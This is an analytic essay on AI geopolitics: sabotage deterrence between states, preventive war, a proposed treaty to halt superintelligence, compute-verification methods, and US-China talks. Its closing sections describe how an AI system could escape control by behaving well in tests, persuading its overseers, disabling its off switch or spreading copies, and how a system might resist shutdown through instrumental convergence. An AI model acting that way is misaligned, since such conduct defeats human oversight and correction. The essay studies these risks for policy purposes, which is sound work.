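Hendrycks and Khoja object to comparing mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with mutual assured destruction (MAD), because under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it acts before the rival's project is finished. The saboteur therefore does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. Its identity need not be known either, since a government that expects anonymous sabotage still has a reason not to start the project.

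The argument about anonymity is right, but pre-emption makes the first two conditions harder to meet. A nuclear power that wants peace can wait, and it will know if the other side has attacked. Under MAIM, a state that wants to preserve the balance has to strike first, based on an estimate.

### Where to draw the line, and who would see it crossed

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", which is AI research and development done entirely by AI systems. A huge fleet of these systems would design its own successors. A small lead could then become decisive, and people would have little chance to notice that they were losing control of the system.

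Abecassis doubts that anyone could tell when a project had crossed this line. AI assistance grows a little with every new model, so a state could approach full automation in steps each too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. A laboratory could also move toward automated research without intending to, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. A model's abilities can also improve considerably after its main training ends.

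Even METR's evaluators, who worked inside Anthropic with the company's consent, could give only a wide range for the speed-up from AI. A foreign intelligence service would have to estimate it from stolen documents and satellite pictures, and might have to use that estimate to justify an act of war.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope states could obtain them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to sabotage a project for crossing a line if it needs the inspections to find out whether the project has crossed that line. It could threaten something else the rival values, but that would be blackmail based only on a suspicion.

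Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure. They have never defined "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, even if they didn't know how much damage would bring a response. With AI, a government may not know whether a rival has crossed the line at all.

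Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with Abecassis about how much time rivals would have. Abecassis considers it plausible that a recursion could finish before rivals could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if this proved too optimistic. Abecassis would start with the earlier lines. He suggests watching the factories that make advanced chips and the concentration of chips in large data centres, both of which are much easier to see than a change in how a laboratory does its research. However, such a line would block a good deal of useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

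### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A threat of sabotage is most believable when it involves the least escalatory actions, such as covert operations. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. A covert operation costs little, and the victim may be unable to prove who did it, or may prefer not to try.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that either the United States or China could physically strike the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that even a cyberattack could be too risky for China, because the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging one. Chinese leaders might accept some risk of American domination to avoid a nuclear war.

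States seem to attack the nuclear programmes of weak rivals more readily than those of strong ones. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. But in 1964 President Johnson's advisers considered attacking China's nuclear installations before its first bomb test and decided against it. The Soviet Union did not go to war to stop the American bomb, although it had good reason to fear an American monopoly. The Chinese and Soviet cases are some evidence against MAIM as a description of how great powers behave. Its defenders can answer that superintelligence would be more threatening than a nuclear monopoly ever was. That may be true, but MAIM's prediction would still have no close precedent.

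Abecassis asked in 2025 why, apart from export controls, nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping a rival's AI. Governments may have carried out sabotage in secret, or they may not yet have believed the danger was great enough to justify acting.

The idea has reached policy circles in Washington. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI hazards, records that a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) raised the option of military strikes to keep China from reaching AGI first, and that many critics called this reckless. The same report, CNAS (2026), argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. The time this took would weaken the case for a strike, because it would allow other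 responses.

### How long the damage would last

Suppose a state's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and an attack destroys a share f of it. If the remainder keeps growing at the old rate, the state gets back to its former level after

t = ln(1/(1 − f))/ln 2.5 years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from asking when (1 − f) × 2.5^t equals 1.

| Share of compute destroyed | Time to regain the former level |
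|---|---|
| 11% | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 50% | 9 months |
| 90% | 30 months |
| 99% | 5 years |

The first row matches Abecassis's estimate for Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. The worm probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Abecassis expects sabotaging AI to be similarly difficult, because different organisations own the chips, the hardware varies, and an operator who notices an attack can switch off the remaining chips. An attacker would have to destroy 60% of the compute every year to keep it from growing at all.

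An attack that destroyed only part of a country's compute could still change who is ahead. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If both countries' compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, destroying 37% of the American total would wipe out a six-month lead in compute.

The calculation leaves out several things that would help the victim. Copies of the model may survive elsewhere, engineers keep what they have learned, and a government could move chips from commercial work to the damaged project. If better methods let engineers do three times as much with each chip every year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year, and the project would recover from the loss of half its chips in about four months rather than nine. But an attack that also hit chip factories or power stations would slow regrowth, and recovery could take much longer than the table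 shows.

There is now some evidence from a real attack. In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* described the strike in the Emirates as the first military action to disrupt a big American technology company's data centre. By the middle of September, more than six months after the strikes, Amazon had not restored the damaged facilities to service, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

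The damage to Amazon's business was much smaller. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported only local and limited disruption, because Amazon sets up its services so that other data centres can take over when one is lost. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported that customers moved their work to other regions. A project that trains its model in one enormous data centre could not move so easily. But its owners would know about the Gulf attacks and would have good reason to keep spare capacity elsewhere.

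Abecassis has also watched players act out the rivalry in tabletop exercises. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued at a slower pace. He had not seen an exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he concedes that his sample was small.

### Why a rival might press on anyway

Even a credible threat may fail to deter. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it obeys the threat or defies it and is attacked. It might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails.

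Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the rival regret the action even if it succeeds. Threatening to sabotage an AI project is deterrence by denial. Abecassis argues that if sabotage only delays the project, the threat will not deter a government that thinks it is competing for control of the world or for its own survival. The attacker would then have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry, which would increase the danger of a wider war. He does count governments' dislike of risk in MAIM's favour. A cautious leader might not spend a fortune on a project that saboteurs would probably ruin, even for an enormous prize.

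Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might continue, but think the threat would still be useful. The rival would have to divert money and effort from research to protecting its project. It might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, especially recursion. If it refused inspections and continued despite several rounds of mild sabotage, other states would have better evidence of its intentions. They also argue that wary states will agree to limits only if someone can detect and stop cheating, so the threat of sabotage could lead to a proper treaty.

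This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that MAIM would stop anyone from building superintelligence. But the extra protection that slows the rival's research would also make the project harder to watch and stop.

### Preventive war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position if it waits. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines when the prospect of AGI might tempt a state to start such a war, to secure AGI's advantages for itself or deny them to a rival. According to the newsletter Import AI, they found that the risk depends heavily on whether leaders believe AI will be very powerful.

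RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an American policy exercise. How seriously participants considered options that might destabilise relations with China depended on how large an advantage they expected AGI to give the first country to reach it.

Import AI concluded from the working paper that experts may make officials more willing to attack a rival by persuading them that superintelligence could decide the balance of power. A domestic fail-safe needs leaders to take the danger seriously, but that belief also makes them more of a threat to other states.

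Wildeford and Delaney offer some reasons for calm. The gap between the two countries might stay small, China could probably steal an American model, and both sides could protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. A defender of MAIM agreed in the comments that a small gap would remove much of the motive for sabotage, but argued that a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability once AI systems did the research.

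Rehman and colleagues worry most about mistakes. They wrote that if each government were watching the other's laboratories for a moment that neither could define, the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that poor information and sudden advances could catch a government off guard and destabilise the standoff.

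Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it gave up hope of slowing its rivals or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer known steps of escalation and regular talks to a crisis in which nobody knows the rules.

Fear of a rival's superintelligence does not depend on a doctrine of sabotage, but announcing one could still make war more likely. A leader who has publicly promised to stop a rival may feel obliged to act on weak evidence, because backing down would make later threats less believable.

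### Mazarr's alternative

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on each side's confidence that it could survive an attack and strike back, while MAIM would make attacks on the rival part of the system. Mazarr proposes an alternative with four elements, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium."

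- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would cooperate against dangers they share, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States would gather much better intelligence about foreign AI, including signs of misuse and loss of control.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
- It would make its society and its AI industry harder to cripple, by dispersing and protecting data centres, strengthening computer security and preparing essential services to work through disruption.

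Mazarr considers the last of these the most important. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to be able to ride out whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. In an earlier chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorted the ways to avert an attack on an AGI project into protection, threats of retaliation and positive inducements. Protection works even if the attacker is unknown, whereas threats of retaliation, he noted, work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish.

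The approach depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps over a long period, with AI pulling far ahead in some fields and remaining ordinary in others. New weapons would still need testing and manufacture, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. The uneven results METR reported in 2026 fit this picture fairly well, but the pace of improvement fits it less well. If recursive self-improvement does produce a sudden jump, states would find a promise not to attack hardest to keep when it mattered most.

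Mazarr's plan also has a gap that matters for fail-safes, because it leaves the rival's project running even though it might make war less likely. A promise not to attack gives up one way of stopping a reckless foreign laboratory without offering a comparable alternative, and Beijing may see American investment to stay level as another reason to hurry. His resilience programme includes work on controlling AI systems, but an American programme cannot ensure that a Chinese laboratory is careful.

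### After a rival loses control

A threat of sabotage can halt a project only while the people running it are still able to stop it. Once a system is beyond its makers' control, their government may be willing to meet its rival's demands but unable to do so. The threat has then failed, and the rival's remaining option is to carry out the sabotage.

An attack might still help for the short time that the system ran only in a few known data centres, because destroying them or cutting their power could stop it. The government that owned them would have strong reason to do this first, so foreign action would matter mainly if that government had not noticed the problem or refused to admit it. Foreign action would be extremely dangerous, because the government under attack would have to decide within hours whether its rival was preventing a disaster or starting a war. Agreeing beforehand on how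 to give warning would make a misunderstanding less likely.

The chance to stop a system by sabotage disappears if the system has spread. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that an escaped AI may be impossible to recall. Rehman and colleagues add that a state still in control of its project could use the system to prevent a rival's strike if it reached superintelligence before the rival acted. A superhuman system that had escaped its makers' control might be able to defend itself in the same way, and the rival would have no government to negotiate with.

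Preparations against sabotage would make an escaped AI system harder to stop. A state that fears an attack on its data centres has good reason to hide some of them and to store copies of its best model in several places. Those precautions would also give an escaped system more places to run. To stop it, an attacker would have to find and disable every working copy, including any in countries that had no part in the race.

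## Agreed limits that rivals can check

Two governments that both feared superintelligence could agree to stop before either had built a system that its rival might attack or that it might lose control of. An agreement would also give each state a reason to show its data centres rather than hide them for fear of sabotage, because a rival that sees no cheating is more likely to keep its own promise. In a trust game, where each side would stop if it expected the other to, this reassurance may be all they need to stop.

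But a state can break a promise in secret, as the Soviet Union did after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which gave nobody the right to inspect laboratories. A serious proposal therefore has to explain how each side would detect the other's violations.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan for giving them up. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would send inspectors into every country. It would punish states that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

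The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones, then settle the controls. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans, under Gromyko's proposal, would have disarmed without any way to detect the Soviet project, which was already under way. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in the United Nations, where the United States could count on most of the votes.

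The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from going further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered.

Negotiators on AI would have one advantage over Baruch. Neither side has a superintelligence to surrender, so both could stop on the same day. But the frontrunner would give up a lead it might never recover, and both would have to let foreigners look inside some of their most secret buildings.

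### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for such a halt, which might last for decades. They think that a superintelligence nobody knows how to control could plausibly cause human extinction, so they are willing to accept large sacrifices to prevent one. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI.

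The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. Scher and colleagues think that neither country could do much alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

The central limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission.

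This ceiling is low enough that the treaty would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could still use models that already exist. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the MIRI treaty with three proposals that set higher ceilings. One allows 10^25 FLOP. The other two, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, allow 10^27, a thousand times as much as the treaty, but also limit how fast a facility may compute. At Miotti's limit of 10^19 operations a second, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10^27, which would give other states time to notice and respond. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, which would cut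 that time to about four months.

A limit on training works only if somebody knows where the chips are. Under the MIRI treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 would need about four years to reach the ceiling on training.

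Developers could still get more from the same chips by finding better methods. The coalition would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance with the treaty harder to check, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that the permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest someone had broken the ban.

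Scher and colleagues are reluctant about this part of their plan. They also concede that the treaty would delay useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race would be worse.

### What inspectors could check

Verification would begin with each state declaring its AI chips, the buildings that house them and the training runs it planned. Its rivals would then check the declaration for errors and lies.

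| What a state declares | How others could check | What they might miss | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips and data centres | Sales records, satellites, electricity use, informants, surprise inspections | Small or carefully hidden sites | Now, with gaps |
| New chips | Tracking each chip from the factory to a monitored site | Chips stolen on the way | Now, while few factories can make them |
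| What the chips are doing | Inspectors and cameras on site | Forbidden work that looks like permitted work | Now, but hard to do everywhere |
| What the chips are doing | Recorders on network cables | Anything on chips that nobody declared | Several months at the earliest |
| What the chips are doing | Controls built into new chips | Older chips, and hidden functions in new ones | Several years |
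| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | A small secret team | Uncertain |

On-site inspection needs no new technology, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, but it takes a lot of labour, and periodic visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so a company that claims to be running an old model for its customers might be training a new one.

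Inspectors could learn far more from the data itself, but no government would let a rival read its military files or copy its best model. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way around this problem:

1. Equipment that both sides have inspected sits on a data centre's network and turns the traffic into short codes. Each code identifies a piece of data without revealing it, much as a fingerprint identifies a person.
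2. The owner keeps the data and gives its rival only the codes.
3. Later, the owner brings the data to a neutral data centre that the two sides have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, so the owner cannot substitute a harmless version, and then test whether the work followed the rules.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install the recording equipment in as little as several months, partly because it would not need the most advanced chips. But they warn that nobody knows how difficult or expensive this would be on a large scale. Controls inside AI chips would take longer, because factories would have to make the new chips in large numbers. A rival would also struggle to trust these controls, since nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

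Companies can already use a simpler version for less sensitive work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined ran agreed tests on private data without showing it to each other. The demonstration depended on security features in commercial chips. Harack considers these features probably good enough for most company data, but would not rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

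In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. In April 2026, Harack still expected a robust system to take a few years. AI may change a great deal in that time.

The methods also have to work together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 of them and warns that a system of checks is only as robust as its weakest part. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method of recording everything that passes between a group of AI chips and the outside world. These records could expose a false account of what declared chips were doing, but they would reveal nothing about chips in an undeclared building.

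### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think verification would fail first on hidden chips. New chips are easier to track because Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Chips already in use are harder to track because their owners have had years to move them.

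The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

Investigators would then have to look for the buildings. The table shows what they might see from outside, and how long each site would take to reach the MIRI treaty's ceiling if its chips ran at half their top speed.

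| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on so small a building | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 23 days |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 7.6 months |

Satellites can usually pick out the largest of these sites. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records would help identify the larger sites, but they would be less useful for the smallest, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

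A state that was trying to hide its sites would be even more likely to escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

The paper presents these numbers cautiously. The 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The paper does not work out how the United States and China would check each other's policing, or what they would do if they found a violation.

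Developers have already trained models with several times as much computation as the ceiling allows, so crossing it would not by itself produce a superintelligence. Suppose a dangerous system needed 10^27 FLOP. Training it at a hidden site would take more than 60 years with 1,000 chips, more than six years with 10,000, and under eight months with 100,000. A cheat would therefore need closer to 100,000 chips, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a site that large. If a dangerous system needed much less computation, a smaller site could train it, and inspectors could miss that site completely.

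### How better algorithms lower the ceiling

Developers need less and less computation to train an AI to a given level of ability, because algorithms and data keep improving.

Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink by two-thirds every year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency with those that AI inspectors might use. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as an amount that might be enough for a bomb.

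If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take 10^24/g^t after t years. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which the table compares with a sixfold one.

| Years from now | Computation needed at a threefold gain | Computation needed at a sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
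| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

After three years, the computation needed to build a model of a given capability has fallen 27-fold at the slower rate and 216-fold at the faster one. At the faster rate, a developer could by then use a run too small to need the coalition's approval to build a model as capable as any the ceiling allows today. At the slower rate, this would become possible after a little over four years.

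The allowance of 16 chips would lose its purpose too. Today it would take those chips about four years to train a model that matches one trained at the ceiling. After three years of threefold gains a year, it would take them 54 days, and after three years of sixfold gains a year, about a week. Even at the slower rate, the coalition would have to cut the allowance to less than one chip to restore the original margin. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they do not think governments should monitor those even if they could.

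Both rates are uncertain. The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which estimated that the required computation halves every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so the sixfold rate lies just outside it. Over three years, the gain would be between sixfold and nearly 150-fold. The study measured how well models predict text, and the computation needed for a dangerous ability may fall faster or slower.

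The past rate may also be a poor guide to the future. Companies achieved it with thousands of researchers and a growing supply of chips, so an effective research ban should slow it considerably. AI systems that do research could speed it up. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The coalition could lower its ceiling to keep up with a steady trend, but it might have no warning of a secret discovery of that size.

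The research ban is therefore essential to the treaty, but it is also the hardest part to check. Inspectors can look for the chips and electricity that a large training run needs, but a small group with a good idea needs much less of either. Breaking the ban with a big project would require several thousand people to keep quiet, while a small project might require only a few dozen. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, kept its secret for years with a far larger staff.

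Scher and colleagues think their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing. They say new methods could defeat it, especially methods that need little computation or improve a model after its main training. They also see threats from secret state projects and countries outside the agreement, and admit that nobody can predict how well the checks would hold.

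They also want the halt to begin before anyone trains a system that can automate much of AI research. Once such a system exists, the coalition would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this problem may no longer have been remote by late 2026.

### What would happen to a cheat

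If inspectors found a secret training run, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and its members could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. In practice that could include sabotage, which would risk escalation. But the attackers' motives would be easier to understand because they would be enforcing a published rule on the basis of inspections.

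These measures might work against a small country, but their effect on the United States or China is much less clear. Those two would initially make up the whole council, so presumably neither could be outvoted. This removes one of Moscow's objections to the Baruch Plan, but it also means that if either country cheated, the main penalty would be that the other started racing again.

That penalty would deter a state only if its rival could catch up in time. The treaty leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI, and a government that withdrew could put those chips to work at once. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A state might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond, but the world would lose most of its useful AI in the meantime. They kept the chips because they thought governments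 would be more likely to accept the treaty that way.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No government has adopted anything like this treaty. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other when something went wrong.

Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations a few days before Xi Jinping visited Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". After the summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits", with the next meeting to be held by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

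People have compared the channel to the Moscow-Washington hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev's urgent messages to each other took hours to arrive, and they sometimes used public radio broadcasts because these were faster. In June 1963 their governments agreed to install a direct teletype link. The Baruch Plan had failed over inspections, vetoes and who would disarm first, and the hotline raised none of those questions. It was cheap, it gave neither side an advantage, and either government could leave it unused. Neither had to reveal a secret or give up a weapon.

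The AI channel is attractive for the same reasons, but it would be harder to run. Everyone knows what a missile launch is, but governments may disagree about whether a misbehaving AI agent is an emergency. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that each country would first need a system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

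The US government was still designing such a system in November. Even a good system would not help while a company had not noticed what its own agents were doing, as happened at OpenAI in July.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute with close ties to the Chinese state, has proposed that the United States and China develop shared terms for AI risks. This would be a modest but useful step, because an official who receives an urgent message about a "loss of control" needs to know whether the sender means a program that ignored an instruction or one that nobody can shut down. Trump's decision to call all AI "super intelligence" makes such distinctions harder to express.

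The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest American account of the talks in November, in a speech before Trump travelled to China. He said the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, published by Mint, reported that the two countries would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi.

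The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue there. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

The two governments also described the result differently. Xi said they should work together against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two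 sides would negotiate them.

Bessent said more specifically that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

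Monitoring would be very difficult. Harack and colleagues considered several kinds of AI agreement and found rules on weapons the hardest to verify, with only limited prospects for verification even after five years of work. A general could keep a person in the room to approve whatever the machine recommended, and a foreign inspector would not be able to tell this from real human control. The promise also covers only military uses of AI, so both countries could keep it and still train a superintelligence.

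The incident channel does not limit AI development, because both governments could use it promptly and honestly while building more capable systems as fast as they could. The hotline did not stop the nuclear arms race either. The Soviet stockpile grew roughly tenfold between 1963, when the hotline was set up, and the mid-1980s. A channel is worth having because it can keep an accident from becoming a war, but it cannot prevent the accident.

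Competition over chips continued throughout the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including those on Chinese use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. China threatened to retaliate. Bessent said that China was trying to develop its own chips, so Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200s they could still buy. He thought China was many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will have to track chips from Chinese factories as well, and a treaty that depends on a handful of suppliers will be harder to enforce.

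Some checks could begin without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests, for example, that auditors direct live video tours of data centres to confirm that exported chips are where the buyer says they are. Such methods can only detect violations, but the paper notes that they could later help monitor an international agreement. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding limits as governments become more willing to accept them.

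The events of 1963 are somewhat encouraging. Less than seven weeks after agreeing on the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect most such tests with its own instruments. The treaty did not ban underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

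A first limit on AI could similarly cap the size of data centres that satellites can already see, so neither country would have to admit foreign inspectors. Smaller sites would remain unrestricted, just as the test ban allowed underground explosions, which both superpowers continued until the early 1990s. But the site needed for a dangerous AI project may keep shrinking, whereas underground tests did not become easier to hide every year.

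## Whether safeguards hold against a system smarter than its overseers

If someone trained a superintelligence at a hidden site, or a government trained one openly and then lost control of it, the only safeguards left would be those around the machine itself. Alan Turing described the simplest one in a 1951 radio talk, suggesting that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

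Sceptics give three reasons why safeguards might fail against a system smarter than its overseers. The overseers might not see the danger, because the system behaves well during tests. They might see it and still leave the system running, because the system or the people who profit from it have persuaded them to. Or they might try to stop the system and fail, because it has disabled the off switch or is also running somewhere else.

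These failures require very different abilities from the system. It does not need to be clever for its overseers to miss what it is doing, as OpenAI found in July 2026. Persuading them not to switch it off takes skill at argument, and is easier if they would lose money or power by doing so. Defeating a determined attempt to cut off its electricity is much harder, and sceptics of safeguards have the least evidence that a system could do this.

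### Why a system might avoid being switched off

All three failures are more likely if the system has a reason to stay on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so a robot that plans ahead will prevent a shutdown if doing so takes little effort. The robot doesn't need to fear death, and the same reasoning applies if its task is to cure a disease or make money. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with almost any final aim.

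Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for many years, rejects the argument. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in a 2019 article that evolution gave animals the drives to survive and dominate, and that machines would have them only if somebody built them in. In an online debate with Russell the same year, LeCun added that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers could write safeguards into its objective.

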